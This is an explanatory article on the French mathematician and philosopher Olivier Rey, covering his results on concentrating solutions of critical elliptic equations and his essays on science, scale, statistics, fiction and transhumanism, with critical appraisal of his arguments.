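# Olivier Rey, from mathematician to philosopher of technology

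## What did Rey do as a mathematician, and how did he become a philosopher?

Olivier Rey, born in Nantes in 1964, is a French philosopher who began his career as a research mathematician. He teaches at Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne and works at the Institut d'histoire et de philosophie des sciences et des techniques (IHPST), an institute for the history and philosophy of science and technology run jointly by the university and the CNRS, the French national research centre. French readers know him mainly as a critic of technology who questions the direction and scale of technical development as a whole, not only particular misuses. One of his targets is transhumanism, the movement to use technology to extend human capacities and lifespan beyond their present limits.

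Rey studied at École polytechnique, the state engineering school at Palaiseau near Paris, and later taught there. He became a researcher in the mathematics section of the CNRS, then moved to its philosophy section. He had made that move by the time Musumeci interviewed him for the magazine *Le Regard libre* (*Des chiffres et des lettres*, 2016). He published his first novel in 1994 and his first philosophical book, *Itinéraire de l'égarement*, in 2003, both while he was still doing mathematics.

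Rey changed profession by changing section at the CNRS. The CNRS employs career researchers and assigns each of them to a section, which covers one discipline or a group of neighbouring ones. A committee of specialists in that section recruits researchers and assesses their work. A researcher's section is separate from the laboratory where they work. Jean-Michel Salanskis, another mathematician who turned to philosophy, had both. According to his *Curriculum vitae*, he passed the competitive teaching examination in mathematics in 1973, entered the CNRS in 1985 in the section for philosophy, epistemology, logic and history of science, and took up a post in a research unit on the foundations of science. Salanskis had already left mathematics when he joined the CNRS, whereas Rey joined as a mathematician and changed section later, after proving a body of theorems.

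### Solutions that shrink to a point

Rey's early papers belong to a single family of problems. The 1989 titles in École polytechnique's *Publications* include one on a "variational problem with lack of compactness" and one on the effect of small holes in a domain. The best known of the series appeared in the *Journal of Functional Analysis* in 1990, and its abstract, in Centre de mathématiques Laurent-Schwartz's *Publications*, sets out the equation:

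−Δu = u^((N+2)/(N−2)) + εu, with u > 0 inside Ω and u = 0 on the boundary of Ω.

Here Ω is a bounded region with a smooth boundary in N-dimensional space, u is an unknown function that is positive at each point of Ω, and ε is a small positive number. The Laplacian Δ compares the value of u at a point with its average nearby, so −Δu is large where u is well above that average. One can think of u as the temperature of a body whose surface stays at zero. At equilibrium, −Δu is the heat produced at each point, and in this equation hotter points produce more heat.

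The exponent is what makes the problem hard. In five dimensions it equals 7/3. If one drops the term εu and lets the body fill the whole of space, the equation has a family of bell-shaped solutions, which specialists call bubbles. Up to a constant factor they have the form

U(x) = μ^(3/2) / (μ² + |x−a|²)^(3/2),

where the centre a and the width μ > 0 can take any value. The height of the bell is μ^(−3/2), so halving the width multiplies the height by about 2.8. The energy, meaning the integral of |∇U|², does not change at all. Nothing in the equation prefers a broad bubble to a narrow one, and a sequence of functions can keep its energy while it shrinks to a single point and dies away everywhere else. This is the "lack of compactness" of the 1989 title. It defeats the usual method of proving that a solution exists, which is to take better and better approximations and pass to the limit.

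The small term εu affects whether the equation has a solution. *Qualitative properties of blowing-up solutions of nonlinear elliptic equations* (Yang and Zhao, 2025) recounts the earlier history. Haïm Brezis and Louis Nirenberg proved in 1983 that, for N ≥ 4, the equation has a solution for every ε between zero and a threshold that depends on the domain. Stanislav Pohozaev had already found that it has none at ε = 0 if the domain is star-shaped, as a ball is. On a ball, solutions therefore exist for arbitrarily small ε, but there is no solution at ε = 0 for them to converge to. As ε goes to zero, the peak of the least-energy solutions rises without bound and its width shrinks to zero, their values at every other point tend to zero, and all their energy concentrates at one point x₀.

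Rey asked where x₀ can be, and the answer involves the Green's function of the domain, G(x,y). This is the temperature at x when there is a unit source of heat at y and the boundary is kept at zero. Without a boundary, the temperature would be a constant times 1/|x−y|^(N−2), which is infinite at the source. The boundary lowers the temperature everywhere by an amount H(x,y), called the regular part of the Green's function, which stays finite even at the source. In three dimensions, Frank, König and Kovařík (2021), in *Blow-up of solutions of critical elliptic equations in three dimensions*, write it as H(x,y) = 1/|x−y| − G(x,y), following Rey's choice of signs. Setting y = x gives a function of one point, H(x,x), also called the Robin function, which is large near the boundary and smaller farther inside.

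The 1990 theorem has two parts. For N ≥ 4, if solutions concentrate at a point x₀ as ε goes to zero, then x₀ lies in the interior and is a critical point of H(x,x), where its gradient is zero. Conversely, for N ≥ 5, each non-degenerate critical point, where the matrix of second derivatives has no zero eigenvalue, has a family of solutions that concentrates there.

A rough energy count in five dimensions shows where the condition comes from. Put a bubble of small width μ at the point x inside Ω and adjust it to vanish on the boundary. Its energy in the variational problem differs from that of the free bubble by approximately

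A·H(x,x)·μ³ − B·ε·μ²,

with A and B positive constants. The first term is the cost of being near a boundary, and the second comes from εu. A solution has to sit where this quantity is stationary. Varying the width gives μ = 2Bε / (3A·H(x,x)), so the width shrinks in proportion to ε. Varying the position leaves only the first term, whose gradient vanishes exactly when the gradient of H(x,x) does. Near the boundary H(x,x) rises too steeply for that to happen. A proof has to show in addition that everything the count neglects is too small to matter, and that is where most of the labour goes. In four dimensions the second term picks up a logarithm and the balance becomes more delicate, which fits the narrower range of the converse.

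The unit ball in five dimensions can be worked by hand. The Green's function of a ball comes from an old trick: to cancel the temperature on the boundary, place an imaginary negative source at the mirror point x/|x|² outside. The cooling at the real source is then proportional to 1/d³, where d = |x|·|x − x/|x|²|, and this product simplifies to 1 − |x|². Hence H(x,x) is proportional to

1 / (1 − |x|²)³.

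If the function is scaled to equal 1 at the centre, it rises to about 2.4 halfway to the boundary and to about 146 at nine tenths of the radius. Its slope at distance r from the centre is 6r/(1−r²)⁴, which is zero only at r = 0, so solutions can concentrate at a single point only if that point is the centre. Near the centre the function behaves like 1 + 3r², so the critical point is non-degenerate and, by the converse, solutions that concentrate there exist. In a less regular region, such as two bulbs joined by a thin neck, H(x,x) can have a low point in each bulb, and each non-degenerate one has its own family of solutions.

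Rey also asked what happens with two peaks. In a note of the same year he replaced the extra term εu by a slight lowering of the exponent, and showed that two concentration points x₁ and x₂ must satisfy

√H(x₁,x₁)·√H(x₂,x₂) − G(x₁,x₂) ≥ 0,

and that the left side must be stationary there. The G term measures how strongly the peaks act on each other, the H terms how strongly each feels the boundary. On the five-dimensional ball this rules out two peaks placed opposite each other at equal distance r from the centre. The left side is then proportional to 1/(1−r²)³ − 1/(2r)³ + 1/(1+r²)³, which increases all the way from the centre to the boundary and so is never stationary.

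### Two conjectures proved and one refuted

In 1989 Brezis and Lambertus Peletier worked out in detail how solutions on a ball concentrate, and made three conjectures about general domains. The first concerned equations with an exponent slightly below the critical one, and the second concerned equations with a small added linear term such as εu. Rey proved these two the same year in "Proof of two conjectures of H. Brezis and L. A. Peletier". Zheng-Chao Han proved both independently, by different arguments, and Frank and colleagues call the work of both men "seminal".

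Frank and colleagues proved the third conjecture, on three-dimensional problems with a further term in the equation, after about thirty years, under a non-degeneracy assumption. Their explanation for the delay also shows a limit of Rey's method. In higher dimensions, the regular part of the Green's function determines how the solutions blow up, but in the difficult three-dimensional case its counterpart is zero at the concentration point. The leading term therefore vanishes, and one has to compute the next one.

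Fifteen years later Rey used Green's functions against a conjecture. Rey and Wei (2005), in *Arbitrary number of positive solutions for an elliptic problem with critical nonlinearity*, studied a related equation, which in five dimensions reads

Δu − μu + u^(7/3) = 0, with u > 0,

where μ now stands for a small positive coefficient and no longer for a width. The boundary condition is different too: no heat crosses the boundary, whatever the temperature there. This equation has an obvious solution, the constant u = μ^(3/4), for which production and loss balance at every point. Chang-Shou Lin and Wei-Ming Ni had conjectured that at the critical exponent and for small μ there is no other.

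By 2005 mathematicians knew that, for solutions on a ball that depend only on the distance from its centre, the conjecture holds in dimension three and from dimension seven upwards, but fails in dimensions four, five and six. It also holds in convex three-dimensional domains. The proofs for the ball used its symmetry to reduce the problem to an ordinary differential equation, so they did not work for other shapes.

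Rey and Juncheng Wei, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, showed that the conjecture fails in every smooth bounded domain of dimension five. For each whole number K, the equation has a solution with exactly K interior peaks when μ is below a threshold that depends on K. When μ is below the first K thresholds, there are at least K different non-constant solutions, so the number of solutions grows without limit as μ goes to zero. The height of the peaks grows like μ^(−3), so halving μ makes them about eight times as high. The result needs no assumption about the symmetry, geometry or topology of the domain. As far as Rey and Wei knew, every earlier result of this kind had needed one.

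The method is similar to the energy count above, but with more bubbles. Rey and Wei add K of them together, correct the sum so that it satisfies the boundary condition, and solve the equation in all directions except the finitely many that correspond to moving or resizing a bubble. They then only have to find a stationary point of a function of finitely many variables. The peaks lie where they maximise an expression combining the regular part of the Green's function at each peak, the Green's function between the peaks, and an integral over the domain.

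Specialists still build on Rey's results of 1989 and 1990. Yang and Zhao start from the location of the concentration point that Rey identified, then study the linearised equation, which describes small disturbances of a solution. They relate its eigenvalues to the second derivatives of the Robin function at that point. Wu and Yang (2026), in *Blow-up asymptotics for a critical Hartree-type Brézis-Nirenberg problem in dimension three*, treat an equation in which the production of heat at one point depends on the temperature everywhere else. They cite Rey's theorem and adopt his sign and normalisation for the Green's function. The two papers share an author, Minbo Yang, and the field is narrow, so they are not evidence of wide influence.

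### Changing boxes

Rey was publishing philosophy before he stopped proving theorems. *Itinéraire de l'égarement* came out in 2003, and the journal received the 2005 paper in April 2004 and a revised version that October. He signed the paper from the mathematics centre of École polytechnique.

The exact date when Rey changed section is unknown. He told Musumeci only that he used to belong to the mathematics section and now belonged to the philosophy section, so he moved before December 2016. Rey (2012), a philosophical essay in *Mathématiques, de l'action à la vision*, still gives his address as "CNRS, École polytechnique". But CNRS sections and laboratories are separate, so he may already have been in the philosophy section while still based at the École polytechnique. By 2024 he was listing the IHPST as his affiliation.

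His rank at Paris 1 is also uncertain, so it is safer to say only that he teaches there. Musumeci introduces him as professor of philosophy at the university, but in the same interview Rey says he held a CNRS post. IHPST's *People* separates CNRS researchers from lecturers and university professors, so he is most likely listed as a researcher, and Musumeci probably used "professor" as a courtesy. IHPST's *Research* puts him in charge of "Science, history, philosophy", one of the institute's five research areas, but doesn't give his title.

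Rey has explained his reasons only briefly. Musumeci remarked that poets are no longer mathematicians and physicists no longer venture into metaphysics, and asked Rey what he thought of being an exception. Rey replied that contemporary societies push the division of labour to an extreme and want specialists who do not think beyond their compartment, and that he had always found such divisions hard to accept. "It has been possible to change boxes," he said, but one must still belong to a box, at least formally, to have any social recognition. His answer explains a long-standing discomfort but not why he moved when he did, and it suggests that he regarded the philosophy section as just another compartment.

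Rey (2024) came closer to a personal account in *Des μαθηματα des Anciens aux mathématiques des Modernes*, a talk to mathematicians in Rennes. He recalled that for many years he had practised mathematics as a discipline of the mind unconnected to practical concerns, and even as a defence against them. Reading Simone Weil, the philosopher and younger sister of the mathematician André Weil, made him admit that this impression, however sincere, had kept him from recognising certain facts. He did not say when he read her, or that reading her made him change section.

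Simone Weil argued in 1943 that pure scientists enjoy the prestige that science gets from its technical applications while priding themselves on their indifference to them. Without those applications, she thought, the public would take no interest in science and the scientists would have chosen other careers. Rey agrees only in part. He grants that a mathematician like André Weil may truly work for the beauty of the subject, but he thinks societies pay for that work because mathematics serves technology. For many mathematicians, then, technology makes their work possible without being their reason for doing it.

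Rey's own theorems are a fair test of the distinction. A public research body paid for both the 1990 and 2005 papers, though it is hard to imagine an engineer who needs to know where a solution concentrates in a five-dimensional ball. The 1990 abstract mentions no use. The 2005 paper does mention, in its first lines, that equations of this type arise in models of chemotaxis (the movement of cells along chemical gradients) and of biological pattern formation, but it then studies them in five dimensions, not the three in which cells live.

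Rey's second claim in the same talk is more open to doubt. Kurt Gödel's theorems ended the hope of proving, from within mathematics, that mathematics as a whole is free of contradiction. According to Rey, the steady success of technology has since provided practical assurance in place of that proof. He suggests that John von Neumann's path from the foundations of mathematics to bombs and computers can be read as the continuation of a single project. Technology uses only a small part of mathematics, but Rey answers that the rest gains legitimacy from its closeness to that part. This plausibly explains why mathematicians feel confident, but it does not logically justify their confidence.

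On this evidence, philosophy changed the question Rey asked about mathematics more than it changed his subject. In his 2012 essay, he asks where mathematical objects come from. He rejects the common view that people abstract them from nature, remarking that lakes are plentiful but do not turn those who look at them into geometers. He holds that mathematical notions come from actions, such as drawing a closed line or counting, once attention shifts from the thing acted on to the structure of the action. His main example is the scene in Plato's *Meno* where Socrates leads an uneducated slave boy to construct a square with twice the area of a given one. Plato concludes that the boy already had the knowledge and remembered it. Rey answers that one can just as well suppose the demonstration produced the knowledge, step by step, as Socrates drew the figure on the ground.

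Rey's mathematical training is plain in the Rennes talk, which takes up the corresponding problem for the cube. To double a cube of side a, one needs a length x with x³ = 2a³. The Greeks could not construct it with ruler and compass. Descartes constructed it with an imagined instrument whose sliding set squares push one another along as its arms open, and he considered the curves it traces just as geometrical as circles. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians proved that ruler and compass alone cannot produce this length, because they yield only numbers whose minimal equation has a degree that is a power of two, and the cube root of two has degree three. Rey adds that the Greeks would have rejected this proof because it moves from figures to equations. For them, geometry covered only what one can see, a restriction that seems, from a modern point of view, to have held their mathematics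 back.

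## What do his essays say about science, number and size, and why does he also write novels?

In *Itinéraire de l'égarement*, Rey (2003) asks how the modern ideal of freedom, which was to shake off tradition and lead a life of one's own, could sink to choosing the place of one's next holiday. The title means roughly "the route by which we went astray", and he proposes to retrace that route, as people mentally retrace their steps when they have lost their keys. Along the way he repeatedly encounters science, to which Western societies gradually gave most of their intellectual and material energy.

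Libreria Coletti, an Italian bookseller, says in its notice of the translation that the founders of modern science had promised in return that science would be the true philosophy and show the world as it is. It would also make people masters of nature, lighten their work, and make them happy by settling them in their proper place in creation. Since science was of almost no practical use at the time, Rey looks for less official motives. Pascal had turned away from science after his religious conversion, but took up the cycloid (the curve traced by a point on a rolling wheel) during a toothache. Rousseau failed with a Venetian courtesan, who advised him to try mathematics. In both stories mathematics is an escape, which is close to how Rey later described his own years in the subject.

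Rey's argument in the book is roughly that modern science knows things by treating them as objects. Its success has led people to take it as the standard for all knowledge and so to apply it to themselves, as some biologists do when they describe a human being as a survival machine for genes. But objects have no purposes, and nobody can learn how to live from a description of them. A culture that takes its picture of human beings from science therefore acquires more and more means and loses sight of what those means are for. Rey compares this to a kingdom without a king, in an image quoted in *Itinerari dello smarrimento* (Fighera, 2013), because the future king, while building the kingdom, has become confused with the things he was to rule.

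The step from method to standard is weak. A biologist can leave purposes out of an explanation without denying that people have them. Rey's best support for the step comes from his interview with Musumeci, where he discusses Nietzsche's remark that the nineteenth century saw the victory of scientific method over science. He says researchers no longer adapt the method to the object, and instead use the method to decide which parts of the object deserve attention. He cites the biologist François Jacob, who admitted that researchers in laboratories no longer ask what life is. This may well describe how laboratories work, but it does not show that the people in them, let alone everyone else, have stopped thinking of themselves as persons. Rey also finds it absurd to defend human rights where man is a thing. A materialist can answer that rights depend on what a being can suffer and choose, whatever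 it is made of.

His remedy is what he calls a step aside, a return to culture and to the human past.

### Plato's ascent and Galileo's key

In his Rennes talk, Rey explains how the method came to take precedence over the object. Aristotle put animals and plants first in his list of things that exist by nature, because the Greek verb behind "physics" means to be born or to grow. Ancient physics studied whatever comes about by itself. Modern physics is defined by its method rather than by an object of its own. It covers the part of the study of nature that scientists have managed to put in mathematical form, and the rest goes to chemistry or biology. This is the mathematisation of nature, a programme associated with Galileo, which counts as knowledge of nature what can be expressed mathematically.

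Mathematics served a different purpose for Plato. The *Republic* divides reality into four levels, from shadows and reflections through ordinary objects and mathematics to the ideas. A geometry student begins with a triangle drawn in the sand and learns to think about the triangle itself, which no drawing quite matches. That habit prepares the mind to turn from visible things to the ideas. According to Rey, Plato cared more about reorganising the city than about building a science of nature.

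Aristotle dominated natural philosophy in the medieval universities. In the fifteenth century Greek scholars came to Italy and Marsilio Ficino translated all of Plato into Latin. Galileo took from Plato the idea that mathematics connects the visible with the intelligible, but he reversed the direction and used mathematics to decipher the visible world. Under his law of fall, for example, a stone that falls for twice as long falls four times as far, and the law leaves out the stone's colour and its value to a builder.

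Rey explains the reversal theologically. In Christian Europe God already occupied heaven, and the Eucharist connected it with the earth, so mathematics had lost its upward use and kept only the downward one. He illustrates this with two facing frescoes by Raphael in the Vatican, *The School of Athens*, where Plato points at the sky, and the *Disputa*, with the Eucharist at its centre. Descartes then arrived at a mathematical science by a different route. He thought that any knowledge of nature built from clear and distinct ideas automatically takes mathematical form. In his view, mathematics recorded operations of the mind, so the mind could choose any signs for it, including those of symbolic algebra.

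A historian could object that this gives Plato far too much credit, since Galileo also learned from Archimedes and from engineers. Rey grants that his account is schematic, but defends its central claim by arguing that the Epicureans and Stoics mostly wrote about mathematics to refute Plato or borrow from him, and that Plato's view was by far the most influential. Both arguments concern philosophers, and neither shows that Plato mattered more to Galileo than Archimedes did. The reversal is also less sharp than it sounds, because Rey notes that Plato's *Timaeus* builds the visible world out of geometrical figures and ratios. The frescoes, which Raphael painted a century before Galileo's main work, make the theological explanation vivid but give little evidence for it.

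He is more careful about Thomas Kuhn, who held that after a scientific revolution, scientists cannot return to the earlier way of thinking. Following the physicist Steven Weinberg, Rey objects that people can still think in Newton's terms despite relativity and quantum theory. He accepts Kuhn's thesis only for the shift from Aristotle's science to modern science. Yet his own lucid pages on Aristotle suggest that a modern reader can, with some work, recover even Aristotle's way of thinking.

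### Giants, cells and states

Rey presented *Une question de taille* at a seminar of i3, a French institute for research on innovation, and used the opening scene of Galileo's last book, set among shipbuilders in the Arsenal of Venice. An old workman explains that a very large ship needs proportionally much more support before launching than a small one, or it will break under its own weight. Sagredo, an intelligent amateur, objects that geometry is the same at every size. Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, replies that one can prove by geometry that a larger machine is weaker if the materials and proportions stay the same.

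The proof uses only multiplication. If every length in an animal doubles, its volume and weight grow by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, while the cross-section of each bone grows by 2 × 2 = 4, so each square centimetre of bone carries twice the load. Rey's example is a man of two metres and 100 kilograms who is scaled up to ten times his height. He would weigh 100,000 kilograms, and his thighbones would bear ten times the load per unit of area, so he would break a leg at his first step.

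Thicker bones would not let the giant support his weight if they were still made of ordinary bone. When the body doubles in height, the cross-section of a bone has to grow eightfold, not fourfold, to keep the load on it normal, so the bone must be about 2.8 times as thick as before. The skeleton then weighs sixteen times as much, while the body should weigh only eight times as much. The skeleton's share of a human being's weight therefore doubles, from about 15 per cent to 30. At ten times the height, the skeleton alone would weigh 150,000 kilograms, more than the whole giant.

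Rey openly takes the biology from D'Arcy Thompson and J. B. S. Haldane. IEA Nantes' *Lecture by Olivier Rey* (2015) is titled "Being the Right Size", which is Haldane's title almost word for word. Thompson and Haldane's other main example is surface area. A cell needs food in proportion to its volume but takes it in through its surface, and doubling its diameter halves the surface for each unit of volume. Past a certain size it must divide or starve. Insects get oxygen by diffusion along fine tubes, which works only over short distances, and a giant spider like those in horror films would suffocate.

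Rey takes from Alan Turing an example of size producing a new form. In Turing's model of the embryo, one substance promotes its own production and that of a second, which inhibits the first and spreads faster. Diffusion evens out both substances in a small embryo, but in a large enough one the first substance builds up in separate peaks, each surrounded by a ring of inhibitor, and cells that started out identical develop differently. Rey connects his interest in such thresholds to his work on nonlinear equations.

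From this, Rey (2022) concludes in *Une question de taille*, a reissue of the 2014 book, that most contemporary political, economic, ecological and cultural crises come from modernity's disdain for questions of size. He argues that when a thing changes size, its measurable properties do not all change at the same rate, so a large enough change alters how it works. The same is true of tools and institutions, so one that serves people at one scale can harm them at another. Surprenant (2016), in *A Plea for Degrowth*, describes the book's example of transport, which Rey takes from Ivan Illich. As vehicles get faster, people live farther from their work, until they spend more time travelling than the speed saves them.

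Taken as a general law, the extension from bodies to societies rests only on analogy. Galileo's proof holds if materials and proportions stay the same, but societies change both by appointing delegates, forming federations and laying telephone lines. Haldane's biology even supports the opposite conclusion. He thought that large animals are complex because they are large, and that whales do very well. Applied to societies, this would mean that a large one should organise itself differently, but not necessarily shrink.

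Some social cases can be shown by simple arithmetic, without the analogy. In *Préface*, his introduction to *The Breakdown of Nations* by the Austrian-born economist Leopold Kohr, Rey (2018) repeats Kohr's remark that a citizen of Liechtenstein who wants to see the prince can ring at the castle door. The principality had fewer than 14,000 inhabitants in 1957. At ten minutes each, the prince could receive them all in about 290 eight-hour working days. The American president, with some 170 million citizens that year, would have needed nearly ten thousand years. One person's hours do not grow with the population, and no reform can change that. Kohr's belief that access to the ruler makes every small state democratic is much less certain, since women in Liechtenstein could not vote in national elections until 1984.

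The moral part of the book has a similar strength and a similar gap. Rey quotes at length from the diary of the Polish novelist Witold Gombrowicz, who sets an overturned beetle back on its feet on an Argentine beach, then another. He then notices that they cover the sand as far as he can see, and has to decide to stop. Rey concludes that great numbers force people into indifference. That is true if each rescuer works alone, but the eradication of smallpox took a worldwide organisation, and it protected children whom no single doctor could have reached.

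Surprenant notices that Rey wavers between saying that everything large does damage and saying that each thing has a right size. In his preface to Kohr, Rey takes the second view. He writes that Kohr's claim that wherever something is wrong, something is too big is "a little excessive", and that what matters is proportion. Surprenant's other doubt is harder to answer. She asks how anyone could fix a human scale once and for all if due measure is a moral matter and so cannot be measured. Rey can appeal to Plato, who distinguished measuring lengths and numbers from judging what is fitting. But then he cannot use the giant's thighbone to determine how large a city should be.

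### Why statistics spread after 1820

In *Quand le monde s'est fait nombre*, Rey (2016) calls statistics a "total social fact", one that reaches into every part of social life, and sets out to explain how it became one. Berland (2017), in a piece of the same title, places him in an existing line of work on quantification by Alain Desrosières and others. Rey argues that statistics spread because people had begun to live together in a new way.

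Rey (2018) condenses the argument in *Statistique*. A count treats each person as one unit, equal to every other. Under the French monarchy, people's public identity came from their family, village, guild and order. They disliked being counted, and they also feared new taxes. The Estates-General gave the clergy, the nobility and everyone else one vote each, because it represented orders rather than individuals. Once officials counted the population, anyone could see that the clergy and nobility, perhaps 2% of the people, held two of the three votes. A king who ordered a count therefore weakened the monarchy even as he strengthened the state. The industrial and political revolutions then loosened the old communities and left individuals in a society too large and changeable for them to see as a whole. Statistics gave them a picture of it as a sum of individuals. This explains what the philosopher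 Ian Hacking called the "avalanche of printed numbers" from 1820 onwards.

Bourdeau (2017), in *Individualisme et statistiques*, points to another cause in the book, the poverty of industrial workers, which was on a scale nobody had expected progress to bring. Physicians such as Louis-René Villermé collected figures to fight it. This cause fits the dates at least as well as individualism does. Sweden fits the main thesis poorly, because its parish clergy supplied the state with national population tables from 1749, under a parliament of four estates. Rey does mention a second obstacle to early statistics, the shortage of officials to collect them, and the Swedish case suggests it may have been the more important one.

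Rey argues that statistics passed from the study of society to the natural sciences, the reverse of what one would expect. In 1873 James Clerk Maxwell told the British Association that his treatment of gases used a method new to mathematical physics but long familiar to statisticians. Statisticians cannot follow each person in a census, so they sort people into groups and watch the numbers in each group change. Maxwell did the same with molecules. To convey how unlikely it is that two mixed gases will separate by themselves, Ludwig Boltzmann compared it to every inhabitant of a large city happening to commit suicide on the same day.

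Rey is right about the counting, but the bell curve has a different history. Astronomers first worked it out as a "law of errors" for their own observations. The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet then found that human measurements such as height spread around their average in the same way as repeated measurements of a single object. The curve was therefore applied to human beings before Maxwell applied it to gases, and the natural and social sciences borrowed from each other.

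Rey ends with the paradox that most people resent statistics because it reduces them to part of a mass, yet want the individual independence that, on his account, requires it. Bourdeau considers this ambivalence the book's real discovery, but asks which kind of individualism is at fault. The word can mean the free development of one's character, the pursuit of one's own interest, or a state of mind that a certain kind of society produces. He locates the contradiction Rey describes in the claim to be absolutely unique. Since everybody makes this claim, it distinguishes nobody, and administrators are left with interchangeable units. Rey's solution is self-governing local communities, an idea he takes from the American historian Christopher Lasch, but he does not explain how they would manage a health service without figures. *L'empire statistique* (Rey, 2024) continues the theme, and begins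 with employees who complain that the people who design their procedures have no idea what the work involves.

### Fiction as a counterweight

The book on statistics has a chapter on writers, including Balzac and Stendhal on crowds and Baudelaire, who despised the multitude and everything that could be put in numbers. MDWiki's *Olivier Rey* lists two novels by Rey himself, *Le Bleu du sang* ("The Blue of Blood", Flammarion, 1994) and *Après la chute* ("After the Fall", Pierre-Guillaume de Roux, 2014), and a later essay, *Réparer l'eau* ("Repairing Water", Stock, 2022). His first novel came before all his essays, so he did not start writing fiction to illustrate a philosophy he had already put into books.

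Rey told Musumeci in 2016 what he thinks literature is for, though not why he writes it. Jacques Lacan had called psychoanalysis an artificial lung for people who live with the discourse of science, and Rey would say the same of literature. Science needs words with a single meaning, and some human experience can't be expressed that way. A novelist can describe it with a different kind of precision, as Flaubert did when he spent days on a paragraph. Rey therefore sees literature as a counterweight that science makes necessary, and points out that Galileo and Cervantes were contemporaries. That is weak evidence, and people told long stories well before either man. He is more perceptive when he remarks that modern societies praise literature but dismiss it as only literature when serious matters are at stake.

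His essay on Melville takes literature seriously in this sense. *Billy Budd*, which Melville left unfinished at his death in 1891, is about a good-natured young sailor whom a petty officer falsely accuses of mutiny. Billy stammers, cannot answer, and kills the man with a blow. The captain believes Billy is innocent at heart but has him hanged. In the subtitle of *Le Testament de Melville*, Rey (2011) proposes to think about good and evil through this story. He begins the book with a militant rationalist who cannot get over the fact that creationists still exist a century and a half after Darwin.

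Rey (2011) gives more of the reasoning in *Mythe et logique*, an article of the same year that retells Max Frisch's novel *Homo faber*. Walter Faber, an engineer who reads technical journals and never a novel, falls in love with a young woman and ignores every sign that she is his daughter. She dies after a fall, from the shock of discovering who he is. Nothing Faber had read warned him of a danger familiar from the old myths. Yet Rey does not want to go back to myth. He says that mythical speech cannot correct itself and that philosophy was an awakening from it. He objects to people who reason while forgetting what made reason possible, and he borrows Husserl's example of thinkers who derive logic from natural selection while using logic to do so. That derivation would be circular as a justification of logic, but not necessarily as an account of how an animal came to be able to reason.

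In *Déniaiser la science*, an afterword to a book on *Frankenstein*, Rey (2016) goes further, writing that Mary Shelley's novel puts scientific thought in touch with the irrational region from which it draws its energy. He relies on C. S. Lewis's saying that myth gives people reality rather than truth. In 2011 he had called that sentence problematic because "reality" changes its meaning halfway through, but in 2016 he quotes it without the reservation. He also maintains that only the story, not rational argument, can convince people of what drives modern biotechnology. A novel can suggest a motive that scientists would not admit to, but finding out whether they have it requires studying real scientists.

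## What does he argue about the self-made individual and transhumanism?

In *Une folle solitude* ("A Mad Solitude"), Rey (2006) starts from a change in the design of pushchairs. For most of the twentieth century, a child in a pushchair faced the adult who was pushing it. In the 1970s manufacturers turned the seat round, and children began to travel with their backs to their parents. Rey holds democracy and science jointly responsible, because both favour a person who is free of the past, looks ahead from the start and makes himself. He calls this modern fantasy of a person who owes nothing to parents, tradition or nature the self-constructed human. In the same book, ten years before he wrote about *Frankenstein*, Rey also treats science fiction as evidence of unconscious wishes.

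In a review of Rey's book *Une Folle Solitude*, Renard (2009) reports that Rey compares the self-made individual to Baron Munchausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Rey argues that a child becomes an adult only with help it did not choose. Someone with authority has to draw it away from its mother and from itself, and the prohibitions of incest and parricide support that separation. The child also learns what a cause is by discovering that its parents caused it and that their parents caused them. The hero of *Terminator* breaks this chain when he sends a soldier back in time to protect his mother. The soldier fathers him and dies, so the hero has arranged his own conception. Rey sees the same wish to be one's own origin in reproductive biology.

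The claim about causes is doubtful. Babies of about six months react differently when one ball knocks another into motion than when it stops short, long before they can know what a grandparent is. Genealogy may teach children their place in a family, but they have some idea of cause without it.

The pushchair is a good illustration because the switch to forward-facing seats was a large change that took place within a few years and with almost no public debate, but it can't establish why the change happened. In 1965 Owen Maclaren, a British aeronautical engineer, designed a light aluminium buggy with a forward-facing seat that folded like an umbrella. Parents who had to lift a pushchair into a car or onto a bus had reason to buy one whatever they thought about tradition. Since the 2000s manufacturers have sold many models with reversible seats, and plenty of parents turn the child back towards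 them. If the direction of the seat measured the fantasy of the self-made individual, that fantasy would have weakened in those years, but Rey's later books describe it as growing.

Rey directs his sharpest criticism at educational theories that leave children to construct their own knowledge while the teacher stays out of the way. He contrasts the psychologist Jean Piaget, who wanted pupils to govern themselves as far as possible, with William Golding's *Lord of the Flies*, in which schoolboys alone on an island end up killing one another. Golding's story is fiction, however, and at least one real case went differently. In 1965, six Tongan schoolboys ran aground on an uninhabited island, where they lived for over a year, keeping a fire alight and sharing the work. Rey could still argue that the case supports him, since the boys came from a strict school and he believes that remembered rules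 hold violence back. But it does count against the idea that children need an adult present.

Rey expected readers to call him a reactionary. According to Renard, he answered that the past never succeeded either, and that people who forget the past will run into the same obstacle. This answer gives people a reason to know a tradition, but his argument about prohibitions also requires them to obey it.

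### People diminished before they are augmented

*Leurre et malheur du transhumanisme* (roughly "The Lure and the Misery of Transhumanism", 2018) extends Rey's discussion of the fantasy of the self-made individual to the body. Inf'OGM's *Le transhumanisme dévoile le leurre du Progrès* (2019), a review on a French site that monitors genetically modified crops, describes the book as having two parts. In the first, Rey explains why people now find "augmentation" attractive. In the second, he examines the modern way of thinking that transhumanism completes.

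Much of the first part was already in a talk that opens with the Sex Pistols, whose singer did not know what he wanted but knew how to get it. In *Il superuomo*, Rey (2014) argues that engineers rarely begin with a need. They develop what they can, look for a use afterwards, and then present that use as the original aim. On his account, aeroplanes came from engines that had become powerful enough to lift them, and people brought in Icarus only later. This is a poor example, since the Wright brothers spent years on gliders because they wanted to fly, and had to have an engine built in their own workshop because no manufacturer offered one that was light enough. But the pattern is real in other cases, and Rey thinks transhumanism is one of them. Homes are already full of equipment, he argues, so sellers turn to the body, and to open that market they must convince people that their bodies are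 inadequate.

People are easy to persuade, Rey says, because they already feel inadequate. The philosopher Günther Anders called this feeling "Promethean shame". People could once recognise a craftsman's hand in a teacup, but nobody looks at a computer and sees something that he or a neighbour could have made. Humanity as a whole made it, though that gives individuals little to be proud of. Rey thinks the feeling is strongest in hospitals, where a damaged body lies among immaculate machines. In *The superman, a dream of the diminished man*, a seminar at the Collège des Bernardins in Paris, he says people also depend on technology physically, and compares consumers with patients in intensive care, who are kept alive only by the equipment they are connected to. *Engaño y daño del transhumanismo* (Barahona Plaza, 2021) quotes a passage from Rey's 2018 book in which he says that business will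 take people's bodies from them and sell them back in detachable parts.

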